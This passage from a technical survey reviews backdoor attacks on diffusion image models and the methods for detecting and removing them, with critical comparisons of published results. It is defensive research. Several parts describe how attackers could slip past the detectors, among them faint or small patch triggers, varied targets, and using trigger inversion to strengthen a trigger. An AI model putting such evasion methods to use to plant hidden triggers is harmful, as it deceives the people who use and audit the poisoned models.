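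Clean models also have patterns that reduce variety. Jiang and colleagues call these natural triggers and find that they usually lead to plain colours or noise, so their method penalises images whose entropy, a measure of detail, is unusually high or low. Without the penalty, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 65% for BadDiffusion, from 97% to 51% for VillanDiffusion and from 100% to 75% for TrojDiff.

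Diff-Cleanse labels a model as Trojaned if at least half of the generated images form one group of similar pictures. It detected all three TrojDiff outcomes with 100% accuracy, but the triggers it recovered worked less often for two of them. They produced the target in 100% of runs for D2I, 73% for Out-D2D and 71% for In-D2D. This is the clearest direct evidence that the success of trigger inversion depends on the type of outcome.

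A looser similarity threshold for class targets weakens Diff-Cleanse's detection result for the two varied outcomes, In-D2D and Out-D2D, because the defender must know which kind of target to expect. The paper's main text gives the stricter threshold for all experiments, but its appendix gives the looser one for these two. A fair test would use one threshold throughout and report how many clean models it flags. False alarms are most likely for In-D2D, where a natural trigger might produce good images of one class.

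### Removal by pruning

After detection, Diff-Cleanse removes parts of the network instead of only retraining it. It estimates how much each channel (a group of weights that produces one feature) contributes to the loss on clean inputs and on inputs with the recovered trigger. It then deletes the channels that matter much more for triggered inputs.

Deleting 1–2% of the channels was enough to remove the Trojan. An existing pruning method that removes the channels least important for clean images had to delete 7–13% in most models to do the same. Jiang and colleagues also found that when they deleted individual weights instead of whole channels, the Trojan often returned during later fine-tuning.

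Pruning worked even when the recovered trigger was poor, apparently because an imperfect pattern activates many of the same channels as the real trigger. The lower quality of the triggers recovered for In-D2D and Out-D2D attacks therefore matters less.

The pruned model needs 40 epochs of fine-tuning on a few thousand of its own generated images, with the unpruned network as a guide. Even then, FID rose by between 2.8 and 4.1, apparently in points, which would be roughly 30% to 40% for a model with an FID of 10. An and colleagues report an average relative rise of only 3% after retraining. None of these studies tested both removal methods on the same models, so the difference could come partly from the models or from how each team calculated FID.

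### Inversion over several steps

Truong and Le keep Elijah's basic idea but check it at more than one step. PureDiffusion starts the sampler from noise shifted by τ, lets it run down to step t, and minimises

E ‖ ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t·τ ‖²

for randomly chosen t. A pattern has to produce the right shift throughout this part of the process to score well. Every update needs a gradient through all the network runs up to step t, so to save computation they used only the first ten steps.

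The defender can measure λ_t by planting a second Trojan with a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model, then recording how much of that trigger appears in the network's output at each step. This works because λ_t depends on the noise schedule and the type of attack, but not on the trigger's shape. If the second Trojan is of the BadDiffusion type, it would give values near 0.5, which are wrong for a TrojDiff model.

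Truong and Le criticise Elijah for choosing a coefficient of 0.5 without justification, but their own formula gives 0.5025 at all ten steps they used. Such a small difference can hardly explain why PureDiffusion does better, and its use of several steps is a more likely reason.

A comparison of PureDiffusion and Elijah covered ten pairs of trigger and target, all using BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, with a single image as the target in each pair. On average, PureDiffusion's recovered triggers produced the target 89% of the time, the same as the attackers' own triggers, while Elijah's did so 50% of the time. Elijah matched PureDiffusion on a house-shaped trigger with a cat as the target, but failed completely on a stop sign of 18 × 18 pixels. The percentages for individual pairs are all multiples of 6.25, which suggests only 16 images per pair, so the averages are more reliable than any single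 result.

The recovered triggers often do not look like the real ones. For the 14 × 14 stop sign with a hat as the target, the trigger PureDiffusion recovered was at a distance of 38.8 from the real one. If the real trigger is zero outside the sign, an all-zero pattern would have been closer, at a distance of at most √588 ≈ 24.2. Yet the recovered trigger worked as often as the real one. Distance is evidently a poor guide to whether a defender has found a working trigger, but it is the only measure Mo and colleagues give of the accuracy of TERD's inversion.

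The three successors' tests against Elijah overlap on BadDiffusion with CIFAR-10:

| Test by | Measure | Elijah | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Distance from the real trigger | 32.90 | TERD: 20.69 |
| Jiang and colleagues | ASR of the recovered trigger | 56% | Diff-Cleanse: 90% |
| Truong and Le | ASR of the recovered trigger | 50% | PureDiffusion: 89% |

The second and third rows agree closely, although the teams used different models. Elijah therefore probably finds a working trigger only about half the time, and these results are no reason to prefer Diff-Cleanse over PureDiffusion for this attack.

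Truong and Le extended PureDiffusion in 2025 in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*. They derived the coefficients for TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion as well, and added a second loss that is low when two runs from different noise change in the same way. This loss suits a single target image, but two runs that end in different images of horses would satisfy it less well, a weakness it shares with Elijah's uniformity score. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the method combines a test on the recovered trigger, as in TERD, with a test of how similar the generated images are.

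Elijah and TERD reportedly work well only against Trojans with a high poison rate and a simple trigger, but Mo and colleagues report perfect detection with TERD at poison rates as low as 2%. The shape of the triggers may explain the disagreement, since Mo and colleagues used standard patterns from the original attack papers.

### Attackers who know the search

Inversion can also help the attacker. In one test in the original *PureDiffusion* paper, with a warning sign as the trigger and a cat as the target, the planted trigger worked 62.5% of the time and the recovered one worked 100% of the time. An attacker could therefore train a Trojan briefly, run the inversion and use the result as a better trigger. According to the 2025 extension, this takes 10 to 20 times fewer training epochs.

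An and colleagues tested two ways an attacker might try to hide the trigger from Elijah's search. In the first, they added Elijah's removal loss to the attack's training, and the Trojan did not form. In the second, they trained step T on clean data only and planted the Trojan from the next step onwards, so that Elijah would search the wrong step. This also failed, which they attribute to step T no longer preserving the shift.

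That explanation seems incomplete. With BadDiffusion's coefficients, a clean response at step T would weaken the trigger by only about 1% before the next step. The attempt may have failed for some other reason, and a more careful version might work. TERD and PureDiffusion would be harder to evade this way because they examine more than one step.

The obvious way to evade TERD is to make Trojan noise resemble clean noise. Mo and colleagues tested this by scaling the triggers down, and found that detection got worse at very low strengths, such as a tenth of the original for TrojDiff. At those strengths the attack also badly damaged ordinary images, so a user would probably notice. An attacker could instead optimise the trigger to look like noise, which is less crude than scaling down a fixed pattern. *TooBad* (June 2026) reports an attack that passes existing defences and succeeds over 85%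 of the time at a poison rate of 0.5%.

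## Checks on inputs, outputs and intermediate steps

A defender can also check each query while the model is in use. This requires generating at most a few extra images, whereas trigger inversion requires the model's weights and a search that can take many minutes. What a check can detect depends on whether the defender sees the starting noise, the finished images or the network's intermediate computations.

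### The distribution of the starting noise

Clean noise follows a known distribution, so a trigger in the noise may show up as a departure from it. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sorts all the values in the starting noise into a histogram with 50 bins, ignoring where in the image each value lies. It then scores the noise by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this histogram and that of clean noise. The cut-off is the average score of clean noise plus three standard deviations, which lets about 99.8% of clean noise pass.

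| Starting noise | Score, CIFAR-10 | Score, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Cut-off | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| TrojDiff, blended Hello Kitty | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| BadDiffusion, glasses | 0.269 | 0.260 |

DisDet flagged all the Trojan noise in these tests. The clean scores are lower on CelebA because its images have four times as many values, so chance distorts the histogram less. The check takes almost no compute, since it doesn't run the network or need its weights.

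Anyone who inspects the starting noise can detect TrojDiff's blended trigger, without knowing what it looks like, by summing the squares of the noise values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values. In clean noise each square averages 1, so the sum averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of √(2·3072) ≈ 78. In Trojan noise with γ = 0.6, each square averages 0.16·δ² + 0.36, which is at most 0.52 because δ lies between −1 and 1. The sum therefore averages at most about 1,600, more than 18 standard deviations below the clean value.

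DisDet would almost certainly miss a patch trigger as small as a white square of 3 × 3 pixels. The square changes only 27 of the 3,072 values, and moves them to around 0.9, which is common in clean noise. With 50 bins between −4 and 4, it would raise the average score by roughly 0.0004. Sui and colleagues did not study the patch trigger separately, because they considered it a special case of blending and easier to see. A test that took position into account could find the square easily. Aiken and colleagues describe one such method, SpecDet, which uses a Fourier transform to look for subtle, localised irregularities in the input.

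Faint triggers are also hard to detect. Li, Ma and Cheng limited their invisible triggers to 0.2 at any pixel, so they add at most 123 to the sum of squares, less than two standard deviations. Even a uniform shift of 0.2 would raise DisDet's score by only about 0.02, which usually leaves it below the cut-off on CIFAR-10. Sui and colleagues also show that an attacker can train a trigger to pass their test.

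The check is useful only where outsiders can supply the noise, and it cannot detect a prompt trigger.

### How alike the finished images are

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a defender who sees only the queries and the returned images. It sends four altered versions of each query in addition to the original and compares the five resulting images. Triggered queries should keep producing the target even when altered, while the images from clean queries should differ.

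UFID adds fresh Gaussian noise with a weight of 0.01 if the query is starting noise, or appends a random phrase such as "Iron Man" if it is a prompt. It then encodes the generated images with CLIP and averages the similarity of all the pairs. To set the cut-off, the defender generates images from 20 unrelated clean queries, computes each image's average similarity to the others, and takes the highest average.

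The table gives AUROC. For the noise attacks, the first figure is for CIFAR-10 and the second is for CelebA. For the prompt attacks, the first is for captioned faces and the second is for captioned Pokémon pictures.

| Attack | Trigger | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDiff, D2I | noise | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TrojDiff, Out-D2D | noise | 1.00, 0.98 |
| TrojDiff, In-D2D | noise | 0.98, 0.96 |
| BadDiffusion | noise | 1.00, 1.00 |
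| VillanDiffusion | prompt | 0.96, 0.94 |
| Rickrolling, fixed scene | prompt | 0.90, 0.91 |
| Rickrolling, style | prompt | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Personalisation | prompt | 0.82, 0.81 |

In-D2D is slightly harder to detect than TrojDiff's other outcomes. Much of the success in detecting it comes from the image encoder, which scores two different horses as similar. When Guan and colleagues used SSIM, which compares structure instead of content, AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.00 for Mickey Mouse and 0.98 for the digits but fell to 0.84 for the horses.

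A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For the horses, precision and recall were both 93% on a test set in which half the queries contained the trigger, so UFID flagged about 7% of the clean ones. If only one query in a thousand contained the trigger, about one flagged query in 76 would contain it. Guan and colleagues also compared UFID with TERD, which can check individual inputs as well as models but needs the weights. TERD scored 100% on every measure for all the noise attacks.

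A more basic concern is that UFID depends on the sampler. Guan and colleagues tested the noise attacks on DDPM, which produces varied images even from the same starting noise. With DDIM, a 1% change in the starting noise should hardly alter the image, so clean queries would also give five similar images and UFID would flag them. The paper's theoretical argument does not rule this out. It treats the added noise as doubling the variance, whereas a weight of 0.01 raises it by only 0.01%. It also assumes that clean images vary more than triggered ones.

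That assumption fails for BadT2I's object attack. Bicycles drawn in place of motorbikes are as varied as any other pictures, so UFID could hardly distinguish clean queries from triggered ones. Guan and colleagues therefore added a second score that measures how badly the image matches the prompt. With this addition, AUROC was 0.94 for object attacks, 0.90 for patch attacks and 0.86 for style attacks, on 100 prompts for each. The second score would presumably also rise when a clean model fails to follow a prompt.

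An attacker who knows about UFID might vary the target to evade it. When Guan and colleagues mixed clean images into the target set of a D2I attack, detection got worse, but the mean square error rose above 0.15 and the triggered images no longer resembled Mickey Mouse. This trade-off protects against an attacker who tries to disguise a single target image, but not against one who wants varied outputs.

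Every check requires five images instead of one. Guan and colleagues call the delay acceptable. Running the five as a batch can shorten the wait, but the service still pays for the computation.

### Attention maps and neuron activations

A defender with the weights can look inside the network while it generates an image. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses cross-attention, the part of a text-to-image network that connects the prompt to the picture, to detect triggers. For every token (a word or part of a word), the network computes a map of how strongly that token influences each region of the image. In a normal prompt the maps differ, with "dog" strongest where the dog is and "umbrella" strongest where the umbrella is. When a trigger replaces the whole picture, the other tokens' maps resemble the trigger's.

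T2IShield has two tests for this resemblance. The simpler one averages each token's map over 50 sampling steps and computes

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

where L is the number of tokens, M_i is the map of token i and M̄ is the mean of all the maps. A low F means the maps are alike, so the defender flags the prompt. Clean and triggered prompts still overlapped considerably on this measure, especially with VillanDiffusion. The second test uses the covariance between the maps, which retains more detail about how they differ, and separated the two groups better.

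Both tests need examples of triggered prompts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues calibrated them on 3,000 clean prompts from real users and 3,000 prompts with triggers from two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. They then tested on the same two attacks, and the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.9%. That score applies to known kinds of attack, and an unknown attack could look different. Checking a prompt requires one full generation.

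T2IShield can also locate the trigger in a flagged prompt. It splits the prompt in half, generates an image from each half and continues with the half that still gives the original picture. If neither does, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. Narrowing 16 tokens down to one takes up to eight extra images, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider the search too slow to use as a detector. The search found triggers with an F1 score of 86.4%, and editing the model to neutralise the located triggers disabled 99% of the triggered samples.

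The search works only if the trigger stays intact. *EvilEdit*, for example, can make "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. If the split falls between the two words, neither half produces the zebra, and the search treats a real trigger as a false alarm.

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) continues the work on attention. It notes that a detector should work whether attackers alter the text encoder, the denoising network or a small add-on to the weights. It also describes a simpler defence, by Chew and colleagues, which changes characters or words in every prompt. This often stops the trigger from working, but it is poor at identifying which prompts contained one.

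NaviT2I uses neuron activations instead of attention. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it masks different tokens in the prompt and measures how much the activations change at the first sampling step. A trigger should cause an unusually large change. The method needs the weights but not a finished image, and longer prompts require more computation.

### Differences between adjacent steps

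*Backdoor Sentinel*, first posted in February 2026 and revised in August, is meant for an auditor who cannot obtain the weights because the company running the service treats them as a trade secret. The company instead gives the auditor a log of the noise predictions that the network makes during sampling. The detector, TNC-Detect, computes the mean square difference between each prediction and the next:

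D_t = MSE( ε̂_t , ε̂_{t−1} )

This difference follows a steady curve with clean prompts but rises sharply at certain steps with triggered ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues attribute the rise to the Trojan pulling the image away from its normal course.

The auditor runs 500 clean prompts as a baseline and records the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the difference D_t at each step. A prompt is suspicious if D_t exceeds μ_t + k_t·σ_t at any step in the first 60% of sampling. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5, where σ_t is largest, to 6, where it is smallest.

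With a fixed multiplier, the auditor would flag more clean prompts as the number of steps grew, because exceeding the limit at one step is enough to flag a prompt. If the differences were independent and normally distributed, a limit of three standard deviations would flag 4% of clean prompts over 30 steps and 33% over 300. With the variable multiplier, accuracy stayed between 93% and 97% when sampling used 20 to 500 steps.

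The log and the clean baseline must use the same settings. Detection got much worse when their guidance scales differed, so Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest keeping a separate baseline for each scale. The auditor also has to trust the company's log, which is reasonable if the company deployed a Trojaned model by mistake, but not if it planted the Trojan itself.

Wang, Gu and colleagues compared the detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Half the prompts in each test contained a trigger, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The T2IShield column shows the results of its covariance test.

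| Attack | Target | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | patch | 50.9% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence | patch | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | whole image | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| EvilEdit | dog to zebra | 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| Personalisation | dog to toy dog | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |
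| Average | | 56.5% | 64.5% | 75.1% | 86.1% |

The 11% improvement the paper claims is the 11-percentage-point difference between the last two averages. Most of this gain over NaviT2I comes from the BadT2I sentence, EvilEdit and personalisation attacks. On the other two attacks, the gain is less than three points.

All the detectors do best on VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture with one fixed image. BadT2I changes only a patch and the rest of the picture still varies, which explains why UFID and T2IShield do little better than guessing on it. TNC-Detect is weakest on the two attacks that replace one kind of object with another, where about a quarter of its classifications are wrong. These are the only attacks in the comparison whose targets vary.

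The clean prompts for EvilEdit did not mention dogs, while the triggered ones all contained "beautiful dog" or "beautiful dogs", so the test does not show whether TNC-Detect would flag an ordinary request for a brown dog. But EvilEdit produced the target for only 46.8% of the triggered prompts, so some of the prompts that TNC-Detect missed may have been ones where the Trojan did not work.

None of the five attacks puts its trigger in the starting noise, and BadDiffusion's training objective gives some reason to doubt that the signal would appear in attacks that do. In the noisiest steps, the network adds nearly the same share of the trigger to each prediction, so subtracting one prediction from the next would remove most of it.

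TNC-Detect was less accurate on SDXL, a larger model, averaging 78.5% over four attacks, compared with 68.7% for NaviT2I. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which uses flow matching, Wang, Gu and colleagues tested only the two BadT2I attacks and had to replace the difference between noise predictions with the difference between successive noisy images. TNC-Detect was 81.1% accurate there, while NaviT2I was no better than guessing.

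Their compute figures are the number of network steps each method needs: 50 for T2IShield, 200 for UFID and, apparently, 7 for NaviT2I and 8.3 for TNC-Detect. TNC-Detect uses steps that image generation already requires. The 8.3 figure probably applies to prompts that exceed the limit early, because the auditor cannot clear a prompt until the whole 60% has passed.

### How far the comparisons agree

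The table above comes from the team that developed its top-scoring method, so it is not an independent benchmark. *UFID* has a similar weakness, and it takes T2IShield's figures from the original paper because the code was unavailable. The papers test a few of the same attacks, so their results can be partly checked against each other.

Wang, Gu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.98 for UFID on VillanDiffusion, close to the 0.94 to 0.96 that Guan and colleagues reported in the original paper. On personalisation attacks they measured 0.71, compared with 0.81 and 0.82 in the original. The gap is largest for BadT2I's patches, where they measured 0.45 and 0.60 and the original reported 0.90. The 0.90 includes an extra check on whether the image matches the prompt. Wang, Gu and colleagues describe UFID without that check, so their low figures may understate the full method's performance.

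T2IShield also did worse in other researchers' tests. Guan and colleagues report 80% precision and 95% recall for it on VillanDiffusion, which implies an accuracy of about 86% if half the prompts contained a trigger. Wang, Gu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 72.4%. The two tests used different triggers and prompts, and a cut-off calibrated on one set may not suit another.

A check with more access to the model doesn't always perform better. T2IShield examines the network's attention maps, yet its average was lower than that of UFID, which uses only images. The choice of attacks seems to matter more, since a check that relies on the trigger changing the whole picture is of little use when the trigger changes only a corner.

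### Repair after a detection

The second half of *Backdoor Sentinel*, TNC-Detox, uses one flagged prompt to repair the model. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt, keeping the original text intact so that every version contains the trigger, wherever it is in the prompt. For each version, a reference model that does not react to the trigger generates a clean image, and the suspect model generates its own.

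Training then minimises

‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, p) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos( ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, p), ε_θ(x_sus,t, t, p) )

where p is a triggered prompt, and x_ref,t and x_sus,t are noisy versions of the reference picture and the suspect model's picture. The first term teaches the network to denoise the clean picture correctly despite the trigger. The second pushes its predictions for the two pictures in different directions. Training covers only the part of sampling where the detector found the anomaly, and its 50 updates take about three minutes on one graphics card.

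In the next table, FID measures how much the model's images from clean prompts differ from those of an untouched reference model. A rise in FID means the repair increased that difference.

| Attack | ASR, before → after | FID, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% → 0% | 39.3 → 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% → 0% | 41.2 → 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% → 4% | 36.3 → 44.4 |
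| Personalisation | 92.9% → 2% | 54.8 → 35.1 |
| Average | 84.9% → 1.5% | 42.9 → 42.4 |

The paper's abstract mentions five attacks and reports that the method invalidates 98.5% of triggered samples on average. That average covers only four of the five, because the repair tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4 leave out VillanDiffusion. It is also 100% minus the attack success rate after the repair, so it counts the roughly 15% of triggered samples that had already failed before the repair. Excluding those, the repair still stopped about 98%.

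The average FID hardly changes, but this hides a larger problem, because a fall of almost 20 points for personalisation cancels rises of 4 to 8 points for the other three. The fall is unsurprising, since the repair trains the model on the reference model's pictures, and FID measures how closely the two models' pictures agree.

Even so, the repair compares well with existing methods for removing a concept from a model. One of these, UCE, left an average ASR of 23.2% and raised FID to 90.2. Such methods work badly against object replacement because they can remove the model's concept of a dog along with the trigger, whereas the repair uses reference pictures of what a dog should look like.

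Wang, Gu and colleagues also repeated the trigger up to five times in one prompt, and at most about 0.1% of the resulting pictures showed the target. They did not test a model with several different Trojans, and the method does not guarantee that repairing the one a defender has found would remove the others.

### Flagging a query and certifying a model

All the detectors above decide whether a particular query contains a trigger. A developer about to adopt a downloaded model needs to know whether the model contains a Trojan before anyone has used the trigger. Guan and colleagues draw this distinction between UFID and Elijah, which judges whole models, and they state that filtering queries does not make a model less vulnerable.

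DisDet does not help with this second task because it never examines the model. The other methods could help only if the developer's test prompts happened to include the trigger. Without the trigger, a Trojaned network should produce normal images, attention maps, activations and noise predictions, just as it produces a normal FID.

Trying every possible trigger is practical only for the simplest triggers. Stable Diffusion v1.4's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. At two seconds per image, testing each token alone would take a little over a day on one graphics card, and testing every ordered pair would take about 150 years. Even testing every single token could miss a Trojan that activates only when the prompt also contains another word, as in BadT2I's object attack.

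Monitoring real use gives weak evidence about the model. If a perfect detector finds no trigger in 10,000 queries, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 queries of that kind contain one. An attacker who plans to use the trigger once, next year, would leave no sign in those queries.

A positive result is more informative than a negative one, because one confirmed trigger proves that the model has a Trojan, and both T2IShield and TNC-Detox can use it to start a repair. Alarms need to be confirmed, though, because these detectors also flag some clean queries, and even a clean model is likely to produce a few alarms over thousands of prompts. Repeating the query on an unrelated model, or removing words until the strange output disappears, would help distinguish a Trojan from a false alarm.

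Trigger inversion addresses the second task directly, but the methods with the best results search for patterns in the noise. Guan and colleagues note that TERD works only on models without a text input. A developer who downloads a text-to-image model can therefore screen incoming prompts with moderate accuracy, but none of these detectors can show beforehand that the model is clean.
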